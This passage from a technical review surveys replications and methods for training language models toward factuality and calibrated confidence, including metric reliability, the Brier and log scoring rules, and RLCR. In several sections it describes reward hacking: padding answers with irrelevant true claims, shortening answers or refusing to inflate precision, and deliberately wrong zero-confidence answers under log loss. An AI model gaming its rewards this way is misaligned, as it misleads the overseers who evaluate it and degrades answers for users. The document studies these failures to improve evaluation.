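For long answers, the preprint uses biographies and Alpaca-Fact, a set of general requests for factual information. It uses a language model to remove claims that do not address the prompt. F1 here means F1@K, with K set to 20 for biographies and 19 for Alpaca-Fact.

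| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision (%) | Precision, relevant claims (%) | F1, relevant claims (%) | Alpaca-Fact: F1, relevant claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 | 50.0 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 | 49.2 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 | 47.8 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
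| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 | 48.9 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Only two of the gains on these tests were statistically significant. One was in FAITH's precision on relevant claims, and it is an artifact of very short answers. FAITH's SFT stage trains on short reference answers, and the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. Amatya and colleagues consider long answers a fair test because the FAITH paper presents a general method for factuality. But Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers to factual questions, so the result is stronger evidence about where FAITH applies than about whether it works on short answers.

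The other is FactGRPO's F1 on relevant claims in biographies, which rose by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain did not extend to Alpaca-Fact, and it is no longer significant if K is 23 instead of 20.

### On-policy against offline training

Neither the on-policy nor the offline methods beat the untrained model. Amatya and colleagues also tested the models after SFT alone and found that the training after SFT changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. FactGRPO's loss on TruthfulQA, for example, came almost entirely from SFT, which lowered accuracy from 41.6% to 23.6% before reinforcement learning began.

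They conclude that the choice between on-policy and offline training matters less than the reward. The experiment doesn't isolate this choice, because the methods also differ in their rewards and training data, and FactGRPO's on-policy stage was so short. FLAME was also tested without one of its main features. Its SFT stage is supposed to use the model's own answers to factual prompts, but here those answers came from Llama-2-70B, a larger and older model. The precision-only test by Xilun Chen and colleagues, in which GRPO did slightly better than DPO, is still a closer comparison of the two kinds of training.

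### Raising the score without adding truth

A model can raise its factuality score by adding true statements that nobody asked for. FactGRPO's main reward term is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. A biography with three supported claims out of six scores 3/7, or 0.43. Adding ten true claims about the person's profession would raise the score to 13/17, or 0.76. The relevance term cannot prevent this, because it is worth at most 0.1.

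Amatya and colleagues found answers of this kind. The model's answer about the garden designer Diego Suarez began with a disclaimer that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the main reward term. The answer about a humorist called Shaolin described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. Both answers come from a first run in which the relevance term was left out by mistake, but a second run with the term performed about the same on the common tests.

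The examples prove that a model can raise its reward by padding, but not that training caused the padding. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the range for models that wrote at length. The filter also removed fewer supported claims per biography from FactGRPO (1.1) than from the untrained model (1.4). The original experiments without the relevance term provide better evidence that a model learns to pad.

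A model can also raise its precision by writing less. Cutting a biography with 18 supported claims out of 30 to the single true word "Chemist" raises its precision from 60% to 100% but lowers its F1@20 from 0.72 to 0.10. Models can learn this shortcut from preference pairs, since the more accurate answer is often the shorter one. Xilun Chen and colleagues therefore trained their DPO model only on pairs in which the two responses differed in length by no more than about 10%.

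When a score counts only the questions a model answers, refusing more questions can raise it. On 500 SimpleQA questions, KnowRL's starting model declined 51 and got 9 of the other 449 right, or 2.0%. The released KnowRL model declined 465 and got 2 of the other 35 right, or 5.7%. The score almost tripled even though the number of right answers fell, and one more lucky guess would have raised it to 8.6%. Ren and colleagues report a refusal rate of 41% for this kind of model in their main results, far below the released version's 93%. Amatya and colleagues could not inspect how that version was trained.

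As a further check, they scored every model's long or short answers with every method's reward, except FAITH's answers, which were too short to compare. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model higher than the model trained with FLAME. FactGRPO's reward ranked its own model first, but only because all the others lacked the required answer format and received −1.

### How reliable are the automatic scores?

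The recall setting in F1@K can make one model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims among all the answers being compared. Amatya and colleagues got K = 5 from a group of twelve models that included five versions of FAITH, which gives very short answers, and K = 29 from a single model scored alone. The untrained model's biographies have an F1 of 44.2% with K = 5 and 33.1% with K = 29. The ranking changed little, but adding one more run to the main comparison moved K from 20 to 23, which was enough to make FactGRPO's gain no longer significant. Xilun Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting the number of supported claims directly.

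The source of evidence matters even more. When the verifier used each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. The articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, probably because they leave out many true details. With this change, FactGRPO's precision went from slightly below the untrained model's to significantly above it, so the finding that FactGRPO does not improve precision depends partly on the source of evidence.

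Claim extraction also adds noise. When VeriScore was run twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. It also counted bare song titles as supported claims, and counted near-duplicates separately, such as a woman being "a community leader" and "an activist". An answer with no claims gets a precision of zero by convention. Leaving such answers out raises FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact from 10.1% to 78.1%.

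Grading short answers also requires a judge model. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades and raised the untrained model's measured accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. FactGRPO and FAITH showed large losses under both judges.

To measure the errors directly, two members of the team independently checked 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 78% of the claims they could compare. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched their verdict on 84% of claims. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so true precision is probably higher than reported. The relevance filter also rejected too many claims. Of the claims it kept, 99% were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. Filtering lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact for models that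 wrote at length, so these drops are upper limits on the effect of irrelevant claims.

In a wider test, *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) ran five factuality metrics on 11 datasets of summaries and answers. The metrics disagreed with one another and often misjudged how accurate a system was. Errors that affect all models alike distort comparisons between models less than they distort estimates of the true hallucination rate. But a difference of one or two points between models is too small to trust when checking against a different source of evidence can change their ranking.

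### Limits of the reproduction and other tests

Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, with adapters on a single 8-billion-parameter model, so their common tests can't be used to tell how much the results vary between runs or whether a larger model would gain more. A method could also still have an effect where the tests found no significant difference. Amatya and Setty are affiliated with Factiverse, a fact-checking company that may have an interest in favoring external checking over training. The team released its code, data and model checkpoints, so others can look for bias.

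Of the five original teams, only Dong and colleagues had replied to the replication team's questions when the preprint appeared. They supplied missing data for FAITH's final stage, which uses retrieved documents to correct answers, and confirmed that they had lost its Llama-3 configuration. None of the original teams appears to have published a response yet.

Other evidence comes from papers that use an older method as a baseline for their own. Ren and colleagues applied FactTune and TruthRL to two reasoning models. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell by 17 to 33 points in all four combinations, but accuracy on attempted questions stayed below 4%, so most of the improvement came from refusing. FactTune also increased wrong answers on a Chinese version of the test for both models. Dong and colleagues tested factuality-based DPO in the style of FLAME and found that average precision was 2.9 points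 higher than with SFT for Llama-3-8B but 0.6 points lower for Mistral-7B. These tests may understate what the older methods can do, because researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

The best evidence against the null result for FactGRPO comes from Luo and colleagues, who used a VeriScore reward to raise the F1 of Llama-3.1-8B by more than six points. Padding also does not easily explain the original FactGRPO result, because in tests by Xilun Chen and colleagues, unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer while supported claims rose and the win rate stayed above 50%. A full-length run by an independent team, with human checking, would be the most useful next test.

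### What would a convincing test report?

Any model can lower its rate of false statements by answering less, so a lower rate alone doesn't show that training improved the model. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) recommends plotting the whole trade-off between usefulness and errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, then after training answers only 60 and gets 48 right. To check whether it improved, researchers should rank the original model's answers by confidence and score the top 60. If 48 of those are also right, training has only made the model more selective, which a stricter confidence cutoff could have done without training. If only 42 are right, the trained model is more accurate at the same number of answers.

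For long answers, the same comparison needs to measure how much content the answers contain. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting claim counts, abstention rates and scores that exclude irrelevant claims. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) tested six training-free methods for reducing hallucinations in models that describe images and found that the reductions often came with less informative answers.

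Researchers should also test for side effects, since a model that learns to decline obscure questions may become evasive about well-known facts or less useful for coding and creative work. They would need to choose the evidence source and the value of K before seeing the results, train each method several times, and have people check samples of both the claims the verifier rejected and those it accepted.

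## How can a scoring rule train a model to state its confidence?

A reward with three outcomes builds one answering threshold into the model. If the model gave an accurate probability with each answer, users could choose their own thresholds. Someone who needs 90% certainty, for example, could disregard answers below 0.9. Researchers call a probability that a model writes out as text "verbalized confidence".

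An answer key doesn't provide the confidence a model should state, because it shows whether an answer is right, not whether the model had a 70% chance of getting it right. One workaround is to estimate that chance, for instance from how often repeated samples agree, and use SFT to teach the model to write the estimate. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewarding Doubt* that the model's confidence can then be no better than the estimates. A scoring rule needs no estimates because it uses only the stated confidence and the outcome.

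### Scoring rules and measures of calibration

Let q be the stated confidence, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule turns q and z into a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

The Brier score is (q − z)², and lower is better. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average score is:

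p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the best report is q = p. Some other penalties that look reasonable are not proper. If the penalty is the distance between q and z, a forecaster who is 60% sure (p = 0.6) has an expected penalty of 0.6 − 0.2q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the penalty trains the forecaster to claim certainty.

The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also strictly proper but has no upper limit. The loss for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%.

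Two other measures are common in evaluation. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence into bins, usually ten, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

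Suppose four models give the same ten answers but state different confidences. Four of the first five answers are right, and one of the last five is right.

| Model | Confidence in first five | Confidence in last five | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

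Model B has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Model C ranks the answers as well as A does but overstates its confidence in every one. The Brier score penalizes both faults, whereas ECE doesn't measure B's and AUROC doesn't measure C's.

### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the right-or-wrong reward of RLVR. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is:

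R = z − (q − z)²

A right answer earns 1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence. A wrong answer earns −1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence. Subtracting the average Brier score from the average correctness, p, gives the expected reward:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p, which gives an average of p². With p = 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the birthplace example, where the chances were 50% for Leeds, 30% for York and 20% for Hull, the expected rewards with accurate confidence are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. The best response is therefore "Leeds, 50%", which a perfect imitator of an informed demonstrator never writes.

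An answer that is certain to be wrong gets a perfect Brier score if the model states a confidence of 0, but its total reward is 0, which is less than p² for any answer with some chance of being right.

### Why log loss can fail

If log loss replaces the Brier score, a model can get a higher reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The reward for that answer is 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% averages 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. The table shows the average reward for an answer with accurate confidence.

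| Chance of being right | 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the Brier score | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| With log loss | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.57 |

Under log loss with a bonus of 1 for a right answer, a model that is less than about 65% sure gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues give the general condition for preventing this. Let S(q, z) be the penalty for stating confidence q when the answer is right (z = 1) or wrong (z = 0), and let λ be the bonus for a right answer. An answer that is more likely to be right never gets a lower expected reward if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every probability p. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For log loss, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches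 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

They tested this on a toy task in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. The prompt also allowed an answer of −1 with a confidence of 0. When trained with log loss, the model soon gave that answer nearly every time. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00, the best possible, but its accuracy was 0%. When trained with the Brier score, it had an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02.

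On HotpotQA, a model trained with log loss did not collapse. It had an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues think that whether the cheat appears depends on the data and model size. The toy prompt also suggested the cheat directly, whereas a model answering HotpotQA questions would have to happen to sample a deliberately wrong answer.

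### What RLCR gained

The main experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to detect that its evidence was incomplete. They dropped the KL penalty. They also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a change they thought might help with examples where the confidence is badly wrong.

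The table compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the RLVR model's reasoning and answer and predicts whether the answer is right. The six other datasets contain questions on trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, common sense and science.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Others: accuracy (%) | Others: ECE | Others: AUROC |
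|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. The RLVR model's ECE equals its error rate on both kinds of test, as expected for a model that gives near-certainty for every answer, like model D above. Such a model can look well calibrated on an easy test. Every method was right about 90% of the time on CommonsenseQA, so the RLVR model's usual stated confidence of 85–100% happened to match its accuracy.

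The comparison with RLVR somewhat favors RLCR, because the RLVR model was not trained to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues got a confidence score from it by adding a sentence about confidence to the end of its response. The classifier, a stronger baseline, came close to RLCR in ECE but separated right answers from wrong ones less well on unfamiliar datasets. It also requires running a second large model.

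An ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets is still a large error, equivalent to stating 80% confidence when 59% of answers are correct. The model's stated confidences on those datasets were also inconsistent. When it answered the same question several times, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1, as if it had given 70% for Leeds once and 60% for York another time.

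Both the reward and the written analysis improved calibration, but the reward mattered more. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 to 113 tokens. Asking the RLVR model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

They also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error, which sets the threshold for answering at a one-half chance of being right. When they told this model to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 elsewhere. This kind of reward teaches a model whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold, but not by how much.

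In mathematics, RLCR matched RLVR's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier had the same ECE but a higher AUROC (0.78 against RLCR's 0.67). Adding a short SFT stage with 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78. But accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, largely because the model began putting random numbers in the answer space. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

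The reduction in calibration error varies across other models. For OLMo-2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with RLVR. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with RLVR, so much of the error remained even on the kind of question used in training.

A model's stated confidence can also help choose between its answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by the confidence the model stated. The winning answer was right more often than under a simple majority vote.

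A follow-up, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026), trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, this model found an average of 0.77 acceptable diagnoses per case, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a single-answer RLCR model, and used about a third as many tokens. However, a single chosen diagnosis was right less often, 43% of the time instead of 55%. The reward gives no extra credit for putting the best answer at the top of the list.

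### From answering thresholds to the same reward

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed and arrived at RLCR's reward. They first tried the scheme directly, drawing a random threshold t for each training question, stating it in the prompt, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

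Stating the threshold in the prompt and penalizing errors accordingly did not work in the preliminary experiments. The refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even at t = 0, where guessing carries no penalty. The published run covers only 60 training steps with one small model, so it is weak evidence against the idea, but it does show that this method is not sufficient by itself.

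They then asked the model for a confidence q and applied the threshold t afterwards, counting the response as an answer if q was at least t and as an abstention otherwise. To bound the penalties, they rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which leaves the answering threshold at t.

The final reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For thresholds up to q, the response counts as an answer and earns 2z − 1. For thresholds above q, it counts as an abstention and earns 2t − 1. Adding up the two parts gives:

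q(2z − 1) + ∫ from q to 1 of (2t − 1) dt = q(2z − 1) + q − q² = 2qz − q²

Since z is 0 or 1, this equals z − (q − z)², the RLCR reward. Training with a Brier score is therefore equivalent to training for every answering threshold at once, with equal weight.

Other weights produce other scoring rules. When Wu and colleagues gave more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, the average became a logarithmic score with q limited to the range from ε to 1 − ε. This score avoids the flaw that Damani and colleagues found in log loss. Before rescaling, it amounts to log loss plus a bonus of ln((1 − ε)/ε) for a right answer, exactly what their condition requires when q cannot fall below ε. If ε were 0.01, the bonus would be about 4.6.

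Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on math problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They measured calibration with smooth ECE, which replaces the bins with a continuous curve. PPO here means training with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. In the critic row, the confidence comes from PPO's critic, which is already trained to minimize squared error.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Smooth ECE | AUROC |
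|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 29.1 | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-4B, PPO | 36.1 | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-4B, Brier reward | 39.5 | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3-4B, logarithmic reward | 36.4 | 0.174 | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-4B, PPO critic | 38.7 | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 0.160 | 0.706 |

The small model solved far fewer problems than GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship, but its confidence better predicted which of its own solutions were right. GPT-5 was only prompted for its confidence, so the comparison shows more about what specific training can add than about how the models differ. The critic did well without any change to the reward.

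They also tested the same models, without further training, on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The Brier model's AUROC was 0.704, up from 0.561 for the original Qwen3-4B, so some ability to spot likely errors carried over from mathematics to factual questions. The critic's AUROC was higher, at 0.734, but its smooth ECE was much worse, at 0.665 against the Brier model's 0.459.

Wu and colleagues describe the Brier model's calibration on SimpleQA as comparable to that of frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their smooth ECEs were close, at 0.459 for the Brier model and 0.451 for Gemini, but both were poorly calibrated compared with GPT-5, which had an error of 0.098. The Brier model answered 5.8% of the questions correctly, so its error suggests that it claimed about 50% confidence on average. A model that stated 6% confidence after every answer would have had almost no calibration error.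 The training improved the ranking of answers in a new field, but the stated confidence remained far too high. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge is therefore too strong.

### Training the confidence without the answer

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to leave the answer out of training. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues have the model answer first, then treat the question and answer as fixed text and use PPO to train only the confidence that follows, a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is a logarithmic score, clipped to avoid infinite penalties. This score is safe here because training cannot reward the model for changing its answer.

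Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. Before training, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. Measuring agreement among several sampled answers gave a much better ECE of 0.11 and AUROC of 0.82, but required generating several answers to each question. They report that training substantially improved the model's stated confidence, including on commonsense and medical questions.

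Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a similar method that trained their RLVR model further using a Brier score. When they applied this calibration reward alone to the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied it only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that training for accuracy and calibration together may help, or that a model fresh from RLVR may be a poor starting point.

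Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, dispense with reinforcement learning. Their method lets the model answer, checks the answer, and looks at the probabilities the model gives to each possible confidence from 0% to 100%. The loss is the average Brier score over those possibilities:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ (z − i/100)²

Here wᵢ is the probability that the model writes i%. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model would write 90% with probability 0.7 and 40% with probability 0.3. The loss is then 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.16, or about 0.62, and training can lower it by shifting probability toward lower percentages. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. Reinforcement learning has to sample a confidence to score it, whereas this loss scores all 101 at once.

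The method lowered average ECE over five test sets for all three models that Li and colleagues trained. The average fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Confidence in long answers

A single confidence score is of little use for a biography if the model is sure of the birthplace but is guessing at the prizes. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, proposed judging such a text by its effect on readers. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The text can express doubt in any form readers understand, such as "I estimate a 30% chance" or "I am fairly sure".

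One method trains the model in two stages. In the first, the base model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model summarizes them in one paragraph whose confidence statements reflect how often each claim appeared. Supervised fine-tuning on these summaries teaches the model to express doubt. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards each paragraph with the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader of the paragraph assigns to the correct answer to a question. The reward is −0.51 if the reader assigns 60% and −1.61 if the reader assigns 20%.

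In this design, log loss depends on the reader's forecast for the right answer, not on whether the model's own claim deserved its confidence, so it does not encourage deliberate errors. An empty paragraph scores badly because it leaves the reader guessing. Band and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B, trained this way, was much better calibrated than versions tuned for factuality, with similar accuracy. The gains extended to scientific questions and biographies, which were not part of the training.

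More recent methods attach a confidence to each claim or step. Wu and colleagues did this for mathematical solutions, where they knew only whether the final answer was right. To apply the Brier reward, they combined the step confidences into one number, trying both the product and the minimum. Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps with 80% confidence in each. The product is 11%, a reasonable figure for the whole solution, so the reward does little to lower the model's confidence in the faulty step. With the minimum, confidence in at least one step has to drop to 11% to get the same reward. The minimum worked better for individual steps, with an AUROC of 0.788 on BeyondAIME, compared with 0.741 for the product and 0.617 before training.

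Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, worked on factual answers, with a method called CURE. The model reasons about a question, lists atomic claims with a confidence for each, and writes its final answer from the claims above a chosen cutoff. The training goes as follows:

1. SFT teaches the format. VeriScore checks each claim, and a larger model rewrites the confidences to be high for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones.
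2. GRPO trains the model to list claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.
3. DPO trains the confidence. Both responses in a pair contain the same claims, but the preferred one has corrected confidences.
4. GRPO trains the claims. Each supported claim earns 0.4 and each unsupported one costs 0.6, so adding a claim pays only if it has more than a 60% chance of being supported. This stage leaves the confidences alone.

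Liu and Wang separated the last two stages because a combined reward had worked poorly, leaving about 95% of the stated confidences above 0.9. They blame GRPO's comparison of whole responses. Two responses to the same prompt usually contain different claims, so the difference in their rewards depends mostly on which claims are true and little on the stated confidences. The DPO pairs remove this problem because both responses in a pair make the same claims.

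| Llama-3.1-8B on FactBench | Supported claims (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 2 | 78.1 | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| Then GRPO with a combined reward | 83.9 | 0.154 | 0.620 |
| Then GRPO for confidence only | 78.5 | 0.136 | 0.602 |
| Then DPO for confidence (step 3) | 82.5 | 0.159 | 0.648 |
| Then GRPO for claims (step 4) | 84.4 | 0.136 | 0.667 |

FactBench is a set of factual requests from real users. The combined reward came within a point of the full method in accuracy, so separate stages mainly improve discrimination. But an AUROC of 0.667 means that a supported claim gets higher confidence than an unsupported one only about two-thirds of the time. The DPO stage trained confidence better than GRPO, even though its pairs were edited rather than freshly sampled from the model as it changed. A clean comparison seems to have mattered more here than on-policy training.

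CURE raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 45.7% for the untrained model to 65.9%, compared with 47.1% for the GRPO method of Xilun Chen and colleagues. Some of that lead may come from how the claims were counted, because VeriScore extracted them from the other models' answers, while CURE's own list of claims went straight to verification.

Calibration on biographies got worse after training. ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189, and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang, who calculated the untrained model's confidence from token probabilities, explain that it benefited from being uniformly unsure about a subject it often got wrong. That could explain the untrained model's lower ECE but not its higher AUROC, because uniform confidence would not raise AUROC.

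Luo and colleagues used two labels for reasoning steps, reliable and unreliable, instead of a number. After the SFT stage described earlier, they added on-policy distillation, in which a small model generates its own responses and is trained to match the token probabilities that a larger trained model assigns at each position. For Qwen3-4B, average F1 over five sets of long answers rose from 60.6% to 63.2% with SFT and to 66.1% with distillation. A baseline that refused whole answers when confidence was low scored 37.9%, because it also discarded the correct parts of those answers.

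The three Qwen3 models' final answers became 56–63% shorter. F1 still rose, so the lost text cannot have been mostly true and useful claims, though F1 gives no credit for true claims beyond the expected number. To check that the labels affect the answer, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped some labels before the model wrote its final answer. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and marking reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter.

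## Why does overconfidence persist under reinforcement learning?

A scoring rule rewards a model for stating accurate confidence, but the models that Damani and colleagues trained with one still had large calibration errors on unfamiliar questions. Many models are already overconfident before that training starts, because earlier rewards favored answers that sound sure.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

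*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) as some of the early evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B. It measures a model's confidence in an answer by how often the model gives that answer, like the 50% for Leeds in the birthplace example. The base model and the version trained with SFT were better calibrated than the version trained with both SFT and DPO. The paper's explanation is that pre-training and SFT use proper scoring rules as their losses, while DPO does not. DPO only trains the model to favor one answer over another, however lopsided the probabilities become.

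Leng and colleagues asked four models to answer common-sense questions and state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The two models trained only with SFT gave a range of ratings, while the versions also trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones.

To find out why, they took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of reward models, and added random confidence ratings. When two copies of the same answer differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher rating, even if the answer was bad. Few preference datasets contain such ratings, so the reward models probably generalized from a tendency to reward confident wording. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) cites earlier work arguing that preference data penalizes hedged answers. This fits Schulman's remark that people approve of what sounds right.

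### Two corrections to the reward

One correction by Leng and colleagues, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on answers with added ratings. It learns to prefer the high rating on good answers and the low rating on bad ones. The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the rating from the response, scores what remains, and then adjusts the score:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score without the rating, Δ is a running average of such scores, and s is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If Δ is 0, an answer that scores 1 earns 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%. An answer that scores −1 earns −1.8 at 90% confidence and −0.2 at 10%.

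Both methods work without reference answers, but neither gives the model an incentive to report an accurate probability. The PPO-C adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so the expected reward is highest at 100% confidence when the response's expected score is above average, and at 0% when it is below average. These scores come from the reward model and may not reflect whether the response is correct.

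The table averages the published results for Llama-3-8B over six test sets, with answers given without prior reasoning.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.5 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| PPO | 54.1 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 53.8 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54.4 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Leng and colleagues write that calibration was worse after ordinary PPO than after SFT, but in these averages ECE fell slightly as accuracy rose. The harm to calibration is clearer in the third row, where the training prompts included a request for confidence and the reward model's bias could therefore affect training. Both corrections reduced ECE with little or no loss of accuracy. But AUROC stayed near 0.55, so the stated confidence remained almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

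### Preference pairs from a simulated listener

LACIE, short for Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence, changes what the preference pairs reward. Like Band and colleagues, who trained with a simulated reader, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues judge a text by its effect on its audience. They build the pairs as follows:

1. Mistral-7B, the speaker, writes ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions.
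2. A script deletes the answer itself from each response, which leaves only tone, detail and hedging to go by.
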